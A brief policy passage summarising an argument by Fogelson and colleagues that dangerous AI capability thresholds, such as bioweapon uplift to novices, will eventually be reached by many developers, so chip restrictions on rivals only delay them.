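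Some capabilities become dangerous once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to reach such a threshold eventually if hardware and algorithms keep improving, though a frontier developer might reach it years earlier. They argue that in such cases, restricting a rival's access to chips delays the capability but doesn't prevent it.
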